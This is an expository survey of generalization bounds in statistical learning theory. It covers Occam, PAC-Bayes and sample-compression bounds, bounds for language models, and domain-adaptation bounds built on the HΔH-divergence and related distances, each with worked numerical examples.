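# Generalization bounds under distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

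## What a generalization bound guarantees, and how deployment breaks its assumptions

A generalization bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on a trained model's expected error on new data. The limit depends on quantities that can be computed from the model and its training data, chiefly the training error and some measure of the model's complexity. Nearly all such theorems assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Deployment often violates this assumption. For example, a hospital may run a diagnostic model on images from a scanner that produced none of the training images, or a fraudster may reword a message until it gets through a spam filter. Two branches of theory, on distribution shift and on adversarial robustness, start from the standard bounds and try to extend the guarantee to cases like these.

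### Risk, empirical risk and the i.i.d. assumption

The risk of a model h, written R(h), is its expected loss over a distribution of pairs, each consisting of an input x and its correct label y. The loss function scores each prediction. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk under it is the probability of error. R(h) cannot be computed because the distribution is unknown, so the empirical risk R̂(h), the average loss over n examples, is used as an estimate.

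How well it stands in depends on how the examples arose. The usual assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): every example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. If someone also fixes the model before looking at the examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. This is the ordinary guarantee of a held-out test set. It fails on the training set because the learning algorithm chose the model for doing well on those examples. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) points out that the empirical risk is then a biased estimate. A generalization bound therefore has to add a complexity term to account for the choice.

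That term can be so large that the bound is useless. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines a vacuous bound as one whose limit is trivial, such as an error limit above 100 percent. Classical theory measured the complexity of the whole class of models a network could represent. This gave vacuous bounds for neural networks, because a class that can fit randomly labelled data is too complex for this approach to give a useful limit. The bounds that work today instead use the complexity of the one model that training produced.

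### Code length

The plainest of them is the Occam bound. Before seeing any data, fix a code that gives every possible model its own binary string, with no string the beginning of another. Let L(h) be the length in bits of the string for h. For any such code the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all models is at most 1. So one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to every model at once, allowing model h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L(h)), and the total probability of any failure stays below δ. Putting that smaller failure probability into the inequality gives the bound, here for 0-1 loss, in the form used by Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*:

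R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The first term measures how well the model fits the training data, and the second measures how much information is needed to specify the model. A model with a short description can store few memorised examples.

ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 11.7 million parameters, or 374 million bits at 32 bits each. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty is about 51. An error probability can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bringing the penalty below 1 would require describing the trained network in about 18 kilobytes, and bringing it down to 0.1, or ten percentage points, would require a description of about 180 bytes.

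### PAC-Bayes

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single model with a probability distribution over models. One fixes a prior P before seeing the data; training then produces a posterior Q, and the guarantee concerns the average risk of models drawn from Q. David McAllester's bound, in the version that Bazinet and colleagues state, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors simultaneously. For 0-1 loss it reads

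average R over Q ≤ average R̂ over Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It measures how far training moved the distribution from where it started. The logarithm beside it adds a small amount to the bound, which grows with the confidence required.

Suppose a network trained on 60,000 images has an average training error of 2 percent under Q, with KL = 5,000 and δ = 0.05. The logarithmic term is 9.2, so the penalty is √(5,009.2 / 120,000) = 0.204, and the bound is 22.4 percent. With KL = 500, the bound would be 8.5 percent. With KL = 120,000, it exceeds 100 percent for any training error.

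For neural networks, P and Q are commonly Gaussian distributions over the weights. If both have standard deviation σ in every direction, with P centred at zero and Q at the trained weights w, then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Increasing σ lowers the divergence but adds noise to the weights, so models drawn from Q make more training errors. The bound is tight when training error stays low even with a large σ. The Occam bound is nearly a special case, because the divergence becomes L(h) ln 2 when Q puts all its mass on one model h and P(h) = 2^(−L(h)).

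These bounds are loose in practice partly because the divergence depends on how a network's weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect predictions. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the divergence arbitrarily large. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, searched for the rescaling with the smallest divergence, on networks for CIFAR-10 and for the handwritten digits of MNIST. This typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, enough to make some vacuous bounds informative.

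Choosing a better prior gives a larger gain. The theorem requires only that P be independent of the examples used in the bound, so one can train on half the data, centre the prior on the result, and evaluate the bound on the other half. Such a prior is called data-dependent. In the example above, if the second half of training moves the network only slightly, to KL = 50, then with n = 30,000 the penalty is 3.1 points and the bound is 5.1 percent, even though half the examples no longer count. Fine-tuning gives the same benefit without a split, because the starting model already exists. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) holds a pre-trained language model fixed and counts only the complexity of the update from further training.

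### Sample compression

A third measure of complexity is the number of training examples a model depends on. A model is sample-compressed if a fixed procedure can rebuild it from a small subset of the training set, as with a support vector machine, whose boundary depends on a few points near it. The remaining examples then behave much like a test set, except that the choice of subset depended on the data. The bound measures error on the remaining examples and adds a penalty for that choice, which grows with the logarithm of the number of possible subsets of that size. Under the formula that Bazinet and colleagues use, the penalty at δ = 0.05 is about 9 percentage points for a model that depends on 100 of 50,000 examples and about 22 for one that depends on 1,000.

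### How tight the bounds are for image classifiers

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results alongside its own. The two oldest results in the table below are PAC-Bayes bounds by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2017) and by María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021).

| Data | What the bound covers | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | network with random weights, Dziugaite and Roy | about 2.5% | about 17% |
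| MNIST | network with random weights, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18, Göring and colleagues | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Göring and colleagues | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | small vision transformer, Göring and colleagues | 37.1% | 99.3% |
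| ImageNet | nearest-neighbour classifier on frozen features, Göring and colleagues | 20.9% | 23.1% |

The bounds in these rows apply to different kinds of model. A classical PAC-Bayes bound covers a network with random weights, which nobody deploys. Bazinet and colleagues get around this by training a simpler surrogate model that has a tight bound of its own, then measuring on unlabelled images how often it disagrees with the real network. The real network can err only where the surrogate errs or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of the bounds on the surrogate's error and on the disagreement.

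Göring and colleagues also bound the unmodified network through a stand-in, a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. They retrain the network five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the data and testing on it. Their ImageNet result, the tightest at that scale, uses features learned on other data and tests them on about 10,000 held-out labelled images. This is nearly a test-set bound, and they place their proof in the hold-out tradition. Much of the tightness of recent bounds comes from holding out data, which makes the guarantees depend even more on that data resembling future data.

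### What a bound for a language model covers

Language models raised two further difficulties. Their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), has no upper limit, and the tokens of a text are not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) capped the loss by smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, and they treated whole documents as the i.i.d. examples. A bound is vacuous here if it guarantees nothing better than guessing uniformly from the vocabulary. Because there are far fewer documents than parameters, only drastically compressed models had non-vacuous bounds, and those models wrote ungrammatical text.

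*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens instead, using an inequality for dependent sequences. With over a trillion tokens, ordinary quantization (storing each weight in a few bits) compressed the models enough to give a useful bound. For LLaMA2-7B at two bits per weight, the bound guarantees that the model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 47.5 percent of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the limit was 58.3 percent. The larger model predicts better, but it takes more bits to describe, which raised the bound by more than the better predictions lowered it.

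Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the inequality in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. In their example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats, and the vacuous level is about 11 nats. The bound is far from vacuous but still loose, because an extra 1.8 nats of loss multiplies the model's effective number of choices at each token by about six.

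In the latest improvement, Qiu and colleagues shorten the code by describing a model through its training history. A student model proposes training samples from its own distribution, a stronger teacher picks one, and the code records only which one. Each step adds roughly the divergence between teacher and student to the code's length, so steps where the two agree add almost nothing. The code takes about one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with four bits in the best earlier bounds. These figures imply that the leading penalty falls from about 1.5 nats per token to about 0.4. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest guarantees so far for models with a billion parameters. However, the guarantee covers only the student, which has to be trained specially for this purpose, and not the teacher.

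A document-level bound covers new documents drawn independently from the source of the training text. A token-level bound is narrower. Lotfi and colleagues state that it covers only newly drawn next tokens in contexts that occurred in training. They argue that this is still a real test because most contexts have many possible continuations, and they found that an estimate of the bounded quantity correlated at 97.9 percent with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. That evidence comes from a few sizes of one old model family, and the correlation does not guarantee accuracy on those tasks.

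Neither kind of bound covers the text a model generates. After a few tokens of the model's own output, the context no longer comes from the training distribution, and Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of generated text may matter more than the quantity they bound. Similarly, the chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds on web text than the originals, even though users interact with the chat versions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* is closer to deployment because it bounds the reward that a model's answers earn. This bound mainly accounts for the error from seeing only a sample of prompts, and it holds for new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts.

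### A changed distribution

The source is the distribution that the labelled training data came from, and the target is the distribution of the data in deployment. Every bound above limits the source risk. If the two distributions differ, the proofs do not connect the training examples to the target risk.

Target risk can be far higher than source risk. For example, a camera system is trained on images taken 99 percent by day and 1 percent at night, and it errs on 1 percent of day images and 60 percent of night images. Its source risk is 1.6 percent. If a customer uses it at night half the time, the target risk is 30.5 percent. A tight certificate of 1.6 percent would be correct for the source distribution but would not bound this customer's risk.

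Here only the mix of inputs changed, while an image of a given scene kept its correct label. Theorists call this covariate shift, meaning that inputs occur with different frequencies but the label probabilities given each input stay the same. It is the mildest kind of change. By contrast, if fraudsters start using a phrase that used to indicate honest mail, the labels change for the same input, and old data become misleading.

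Under covariate shift, one can in principle correct for the change by weighting each source example by its density ratio, which is the input's probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. In the example, a night image has a ratio of 50 and a day image about 0.5. The largest ratio, written β∞, shows how heavily the correction may have to rely on a few examples. The method requires overlap, meaning that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. Without night images in training, overlap fails, and the source data are compatible with any error rate at night, so the customer's risk could be anywhere between 0.5 and 50.5 percent.

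With labelled data from the target distribution, the i.i.d. theorem applies and no new theory is needed. The problem is hard when the target labels are missing. Göring and colleagues report that their certificate extends to ImageNet-V2, a later collection of images for the same classes, with a bound of 43.0 percent for a classifier whose error is 37.5 percent. But they built and tested that classifier on labelled ImageNet-V2 images, so they were applying the i.i.d. theorem to a new distribution. They attribute the wider gap between error and bound, 5.5 points against 2.2 on ImageNet, to the harder setting, but sample size explains it. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, a fifth of them are used for evaluation, and their formula with 2,000 examples gives 5.5 points by itself.

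### Altered inputs

An adversary breaks the assumption differently, by choosing changes to the inputs based on the model. The original inputs may well come from the source distribution, but the altered inputs the model receives are no longer independent of the model.

To say anything precise, one has to state what the adversary may do. The perturbation set B(x) contains the altered versions of x that the adversary is allowed to substitute for it, for instance all images that differ from x by at most a small amount in each pixel. The adversarial risk is the probability that at least one allowed alteration of a random input makes the model err:

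adversarial risk of h = probability, over (x, y), that some x′ in B(x) has h(x′) ≠ y.

Adversarial risk counts an input as an error if at least one allowed alteration fools the model. Suppose that for every input, one allowed alteration in a million does so. The error rate under random alterations is then one in a million, too low for any practical test to detect, but the adversarial risk is 100 percent. A low ordinary risk therefore gives no assurance about adversarial risk. Göring and colleagues warn that their certificate does not cover robustness or the overall safety of a deployment.

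### Four views of what can be guaranteed

Domain-adaptation theory keeps the bound for the source distribution and adds a distance between the source and target distributions. One such distance is the HΔH-divergence, which compares how often pairs of models disagree on each distribution. Work on adversarial robustness specifies the allowed input perturbations in advance and bounds the error under the worst of them, for example by using an adversarial loss in a PAC-Bayes bound.

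A more cautious approach is to test the deployment data first and issue a guarantee only if they pass. Sceptics doubt all of these approaches where safety is at stake, because they think nobody can measure the distance to a situation that has not yet arisen or list everything a capable adversary might do.

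## Bounding deployment error by training error plus a distance between distributions

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a model for a target distribution when nearly all the labelled data come from a different source distribution. A typical case is a spam filter that a company trains on its existing users' mail and then gives to a new user who has not marked any messages yet. Researchers expect the filter's error on the new mail to depend on its error on the old mail and on how much the two kinds of mail differ. The company can measure the error on the old mail because those messages are labelled, and it may be able to measure the difference without labels. The sum of these two quantities would then be an upper bound on the filter's error for the new user.

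The best-known theorem of this kind appears in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). It refines an earlier bound in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006).

### Why total variation distance is too strict

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common. Under covariate shift, the target risk can exceed the source risk by at most this distance, because the inputs a model gets wrong are one such set. If the labelling rule also changes, the bound needs another term for how often the old and new rules differ.

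Ben-David and colleagues raise two objections to this bound. One is that total variation counts differences that don't affect any model's error. Suppose a new camera stamps a serial number in the corner of every target image, and no source image has one. The distance is then 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if no model under consideration uses the corner and all of them work as well as before. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) also note that the distance can be large even when adaptation is easy.

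The other objection is that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of 10,000 photographs will normally have no photograph in common. The set of photographs in the source sample then has frequency 1 in that sample and 0 in the other. A naive estimate of the distance is therefore 1, even if both samples came from the same camera on the same day.

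### Measuring only the disagreements between models

Both problems become manageable if one looks only at sets of inputs that matter to the models under consideration. Let H be the class of those models, for example all linear classifiers on a given list of features. The HΔH-divergence compares how often two models from H disagree on source inputs and on target inputs, and takes the pair for which the difference is largest:

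d = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |.

P_S and P_T are probabilities under the source and the target. The maximum is strictly a supremum, because there may be no pair that attains it. The formula contains no labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to count the disagreements. Half of d is never more than the total variation distance, and the stamped serial number adds nothing to d if no model in H uses the corner. The value of d computed on samples converges to the true value if H has finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way.

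The bound follows from three steps. Let h be the deployed model, and let h* be the model in H with the smallest sum of source and target risk. That sum is the joint error λ.

1. If h errs on a target input, then either h* errs on it too or the two models disagree. So R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
2. Since h and h* are both in H, their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. So P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + d/2.
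3. Two models can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them errs on it. So P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

Putting these together gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d/2 + λ.

The camera system described earlier has a source risk of 1.6 percent and a target risk of 30.5 percent. The share of night images rises from 1 to 50 percent, so half the divergence is at most 0.49. It reaches 0.49 if H contains two models that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image. If H also contains a model that errs on 1 percent of day images and 2 percent of night images, λ is at most 2.5 percent. Adding the source risk, half the divergence and λ gives a bound of about 53 percent. This is far above the true 30.5 percent because the divergence allows for models that do much worse at night than the camera system's model.

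### What the joint error assumes

The i.i.d. theorems can bound the source risk, and the divergence depends only on unlabelled data, but the joint error λ contains a target risk, which depends on target labels. In ordinary learning, a large training sample reveals when a class has no good model, because every model in it then has a high training error. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that domain adaptation lacks this safeguard. Some model in H may fit the true labels on the source while every model in H fits them poorly on the target, and the source data would not reveal this.

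They nonetheless believed that such cases do not arise in realistic problems when H is rich enough, because the labelling rule is usually about as simple in one domain as in the other. Their 2010 paper uses Amazon product reviews as an example. A classifier that gives positive weight to positive words and negative weight to negative ones should work for both books and kitchenware, so λ should be small. A small λ is still an assumption about the problem, but it is weaker than covariate shift in one respect, because the labelling rule may change between the domains as long as one model in H does well in both.

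Enlarging H can only lower λ, because it adds candidates for h*, but it can only raise the divergence, because it adds pairs of models. A good choice is a class just rich enough to solve the task in both domains.

### Estimating the distance by telling the two domains apart

To estimate the distance, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Take equally many unlabelled inputs from each, mark them by origin, and train the domain classifier on these marks. Let A be the set of inputs that it assigns to the source. It errs on source inputs outside A and on target inputs inside A, so its error rate is

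err = ½ · [ (1 − P_S(A)) + P_T(A) ].

Rearranging gives P_S(A) − P_T(A) = 1 − 2·err. The estimated distance is twice this difference, or 2(1 − 2·err). A classifier that is no better than guessing has an error of 0.5 and gives a distance of 0, while a perfect one gives the maximum of 2.

For example, suppose a model has a source error of 0.05 and the domain classifier errs on 35 percent of inputs. The estimated distance is 2(1 − 0.7) = 0.6. If λ is assumed to be 0.04, the formula gives

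0.05 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.39.

### Why 0.39 is not a certificate

The theorem needs the largest difference over all pairs of models, but one domain classifier gives only a lower bound on that difference, so it would be wrong to tell a customer that the model will err on at most 39 percent of target inputs. If another team trained a domain classifier with an error of 25 percent, the estimated distance would rise to 1.0 and the total to 0.59, although neither the model nor the data had changed. Finding the best linear domain classifier is NP-hard, so practitioners minimise a smooth substitute for the error instead. Ben-David and colleagues stated in 2006 that the resulting estimate does not give a valid upper bound on the target error.

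The domain classifier may also come from the wrong class. The theorem concerns regions where two models disagree, and a single model from H may be unable to pick out such a region. Suppose every input has two yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time in both domains. The features are independent in the source and always match in the target. If each model in H uses only one feature, no domain classifier from H does better than guessing, and the estimated distance is 0. But the model that uses the first feature disagrees with the model that uses the second on half of all source inputs and on no target inputs, so the true HΔH-divergence is 1. The 2006 bound used a distance measured with single models. The 2010 version replaced it with the divergence over disagreements, but its experiments still trained a single linear classifier. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem needs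 an upper bound on the divergence and that their estimate is a lower bound.

The calculation assumed that λ was 0.04. If λ were 0.30, the total would be 0.65, yet the source labels and unlabelled target inputs could be the same. Estimating λ requires target labels, and the 2010 paper observes that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source model.

The example also leaves out sampling error. For linear classifiers on 1,600 word features, the theorem adds about 9.7 to the bound to allow for estimating the divergence from 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. Any value above 1 makes the bound useless. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues left the term out of their experiments and said they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds.

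For a large neural network, the bound usually fails for a simpler reason. If a network in the class can separate the two samples perfectly, the estimated distance is 2. The bound adds half this distance, so it is at least 1, and therefore vacuous, whatever the source error and λ are. A network with enough capacity to memorise the samples can separate them even when both come from the same distribution. Testing the domain classifier on fresh inputs stops memorisation from inflating the estimate, but the result is again only a lower bound on the distance.

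### What the estimate has been useful for

The estimate has been more successful as a guide to design. In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues adapted a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, from the *Wall Street Journal* to biomedical abstracts. They trained it on 100 labelled newspaper sentences and used 500,000 unlabelled words per domain to estimate the distance between the domains. They compared raw features, random combinations of them, and features from structural correspondence learning, which describes each word feature by how often it occurs with features that are common in both domains.

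| Features | Training loss | Estimated distance (0 to 2) | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

A linear classifier on the raw features could tell newspaper from journal text about 95 percent of the time. Random combinations of these features hid the difference but also destroyed the information needed for tagging. The best features had both a low training loss and a small distance, as the bound suggests. But the distance gave a poor limit on error, since half the distance for the raw features is 0.90, while the tagger's actual error was 0.25.

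The theory also applies when a few target labels are available and one trains on a weighted sum of source and target errors, with weight α on the target. Raising α shrinks the contribution of the distance and λ, which is proportional to 1 − α, but makes the result depend more on the small target sample. Using values similar to those of their review data, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, the bound is lowest when the source data is ignored entirely, however much of it there is. In their experiments, the α that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low test error. However, the approximation was too large to be a useful limit on the error. For a classifier trained on book or DVD reviews and tested on clothing reviews, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing on this task.

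### Later distances

Mansour and colleagues extended the method beyond classification to other losses, such as the absolute difference between two predictions in regression. For any two models in H, the average loss between their predictions can differ between the source and the target. Their discrepancy distance is the largest such difference over all pairs of models in H. With the 0-1 loss, it equals half the HΔH-divergence.

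Mansour and colleagues also rearranged the bound into a sum of the lowest target risk in the class, the discrepancy, and two disagreements on the source: between h and the best source model, and between the best source model and the best target model. Suppose the two domains are identical and h, the best model for both, errs 10 percent of the time. The HΔH bound is 30 percent, because the 10 percent source error is added to a λ of 20 percent, which is the sum of h's errors on the two domains. The rearranged bound is exactly 10 percent, but it still depends on the best target model, which nobody can identify without target labels.

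Mansour and colleagues also use the discrepancy to correct the source data. They weight the source examples to make the discrepancy from the target sample as small as possible. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves that if the loss between any two models is a linear function of certain features, weights that match the average of those features in the two domains make the discrepancy zero. The source and target risks then differ by at most λ.

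Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, narrowed the search for the worst pair. The proof above uses only the disagreement between h and h*, and only h* is unknown. Their disparity discrepancy therefore fixes h, the model being evaluated, and searches for the model h′ whose rate of disagreement with h rises most from source to target. The discrepancy is never larger than half the HΔH-divergence, and it is easier to compute. One trains h′ to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Since training may miss the worst h′, the computed value is again a lower bound on the true discrepancy.

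Zhang and colleagues also replaced the 0-1 loss with a margin loss. Multiclass networks give each label a score, and the margin is half the difference between the correct label's score and the highest other score. The loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value ρ. A larger ρ shrinks the allowance for sampling error but makes it harder to keep the source loss low. One part of that allowance grows with the square of the number of classes, so the bound can still be very loose when there are many. Their λ still sums losses over source and target, now using the margin loss, so calculating it still requires target labels.

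An f-divergence takes the ratio of source density to target density at each input, applies a convex function to it, and averages the result over the target. Different functions give total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Pearson χ² divergence. In *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved a bound using a version of these divergences restricted to losses between models in H, so that it can be estimated from samples. They wanted to bring the theory closer to practice, because the most popular training method of the time minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but its users justified it with the HΔH bound. In their experiments, the χ² version outperformed earlier methods. All these bounds add a distance to the source risk, while another family multiplies source errors by density ratios.

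The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart inputs are. It is the smallest average distance that the source's probability mass must move to turn it into the target. If a new camera makes every image slightly brighter, the total variation may be 1 while the Wasserstein distance is small. A bound based on the Wasserstein distance requires that the model's outputs change slowly as the input changes, and it multiplies the distance by a constant for the steepest change allowed. If a network's steepness is not controlled, that constant can be large enough to make the bound vacuous. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works similarly, comparing the averages of smooth functions on the two distributions.

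*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates published bounds and marks those with a term that the available data cannot estimate. It marks every bound that uses the HΔH-divergence, the discrepancy, the MMD or the Wasserstein distance. Changing the distance can make a bound tighter or easier to optimise, but λ or a similar term remains, and later proofs showed that the assumption behind this term is necessary.

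### Training for features that hide the domain

Ben-David and colleagues ended their 2006 analysis by suggesting that an algorithm could learn features that keep both the source error and the distance low, since the distance depends on the features the classifier sees. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky did this in 2015 with the domain-adversarial neural network, which *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) describes in detail.

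The network's feature extractor turns inputs from both domains into features. A task network, trained on the labelled source examples, predicts labels from these features, and a domain discriminator predicts from the same features which domain an input came from. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower its own error, and adjusts the extractor to lower the task error and raise the discriminator's error. In practice, a gradient reversal layer sits between the extractor and the discriminator. It passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so one ordinary training procedure can make both adjustments.

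Suppose this raises the discriminator's error in the worked example from 35 to 50 percent. The estimated distance then falls to zero, and the formula gives 0.09 instead of 0.39. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) takes the bound as a reason to expect better results on the target when the divergence is smaller.

The new total of 0.09 has a weaker basis than the old 0.39. The extractor was trained to make this particular discriminator fail, so a fresh or larger discriminator may still separate the domains. Also, the value 0.04 for λ was the joint error of models using the original inputs. Sicilia and colleagues point out that after training, the bound depends on the joint error of models using the new features, which can be much higher. They cite a result by Fredrik Johansson and colleagues that a feature map always raises the joint error if it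 discards information and so cannot be inverted. Sicilia and colleagues say it is unclear how large this increase is in practice, and they assume in their own analysis that it is small.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the pressure towards invariance on PACS, a benchmark of objects shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It aligned the training domains with one another, using alignment weights from 0 to 10. Target accuracy was highest at a moderate weight. At 10, the differences between the training domains had almost disappeared, but target accuracy collapsed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, explains that, in general, making the inputs look alike cannot supply labels for regions where the source has no information.

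Applied papers often use the bound only to motivate a design. *Cross-Temperature Defect Identification in Atomistic Simulations via Multi-Level Domain Alignment* (2026) trains a model to find crystal defects in low-temperature simulations and applies it at high temperature. It presents the bound in a "schematic form", with an approximate inequality and a general term for "model mismatch", to explain why removing thermal noise and aligning features should help. This is a sensible use of the theory, but it doesn't bound the model's error at high temperature.

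### Recent theory of alignment methods

The classical theorems treat the features as given, but alignment methods learn them from the same data. Vural and Karaca (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, bound the target loss when the features and the classifier are learned together, with either the MMD or an adversarial discriminator as the distance. They show that a sample size growing with the square of the network's depth and the square of its width is sufficient. Doubling the width therefore requires at most four times as much data, and smaller samples may also work. They also recommend weighting the labelled target examples in proportion to the square root of their number, so that training does not overfit a small sample. With 100 target labels instead of 400, one would halve the weight.

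Other recent work tries to align labels as well as inputs. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) deals with domains that share only some of their classes and bounds the target error using a χ² divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. This divergence captures changes in labelling that comparing inputs alone would miss. But the target labels are unknown, so the algorithm substitutes the model's own predictions, which it updates during training. If the predictions are wrong, the measured divergence is wrong too. The bound also contains constants that users must set as hyperparameters.

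Another approach is to train on many domains and ask how many are needed. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) answers this with a new complexity measure, the domain shattering dimension, assuming only that some model has reasonably small error in every domain. The dimension is small when the domains are close under a refined version of Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, and a single training domain is enough if they are all similar. This approach does not require measuring the distance to a particular target, but the training domains must be representative of those where the model will be used.

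Nearly all of these results assume that the target distribution is fixed. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) criticises existing theory for this assumption and studies deployments that switch between hidden regimes over time. For example, the spam filter's new user may change jobs, and an estimate based on last month's mail would then describe the old distribution.

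## PAC-Bayes bounds for a changed distribution, and their computed values

The HΔH bound depends on the worst pair of models in a class, and nobody can find that pair for a neural network. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this search because they concern models drawn from a posterior Q. They can compare two domains by how often a random pair from Q disagrees in each. Sampling pairs and counting their disagreements gives an estimate of this rate, so these bounds are the best candidates for a computable limit on a neural network's target risk.

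### Disagreement and shared error

Take a task with two classes and draw two models independently from Q. If exactly one of them errs on an input, they disagree. If both err, they agree on the wrong class. The pair therefore makes one error wherever the models disagree, two wherever both are wrong, and none elsewhere. Averaging over inputs and pairs, and halving the result, gives

average risk over Q = D/2 + J.

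The disagreement D is the probability that two models drawn from Q give a random input different labels. The shared error J is the probability that both models mislabel the input. Most papers call J the expected joint error, but "shared error" avoids confusion with the joint error λ in the HΔH bound.

D can be estimated on the target from unlabelled inputs, but estimating J there requires labels. Suppose two models from Q disagree on 4 percent of source inputs and are both wrong on 1 percent, which makes the source risk 3 percent. On the target they disagree on 10 percent. If they are still both wrong on 1 percent, the target risk is 6 percent. If all the models have learned the same misleading cue, the two might both be wrong on 20 percent, which would make the risk 25 percent, and the unlabelled data could look the same in both cases.

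The identity holds only for two classes, because with three or more, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) approximated the terms of the two-class theory for neural networks on multiclass tasks and concluded that the theory does not extend easily to such tasks.

### The additive bound

Writing the identity once for the target and once for the source, and subtracting, gives

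R_T − R_S = (D_T − D_S)/2 + (J_T − J_S),

where both risks are averages over Q. Taking absolute values on the right turns this into an upper bound:

R_T ≤ R_S + |D_T − D_S|/2 + |J_T − J_S|.

Pascal Germain and co-authors published a first version in 2013. The tighter form above comes from the long version of that paper, *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2018). The difference in disagreement is never more than half the HΔH-divergence, because an average over pairs cannot exceed the maximum. If the two domains are identical, both added terms are zero and the bound equals the source risk, whereas the HΔH bound still adds λ.

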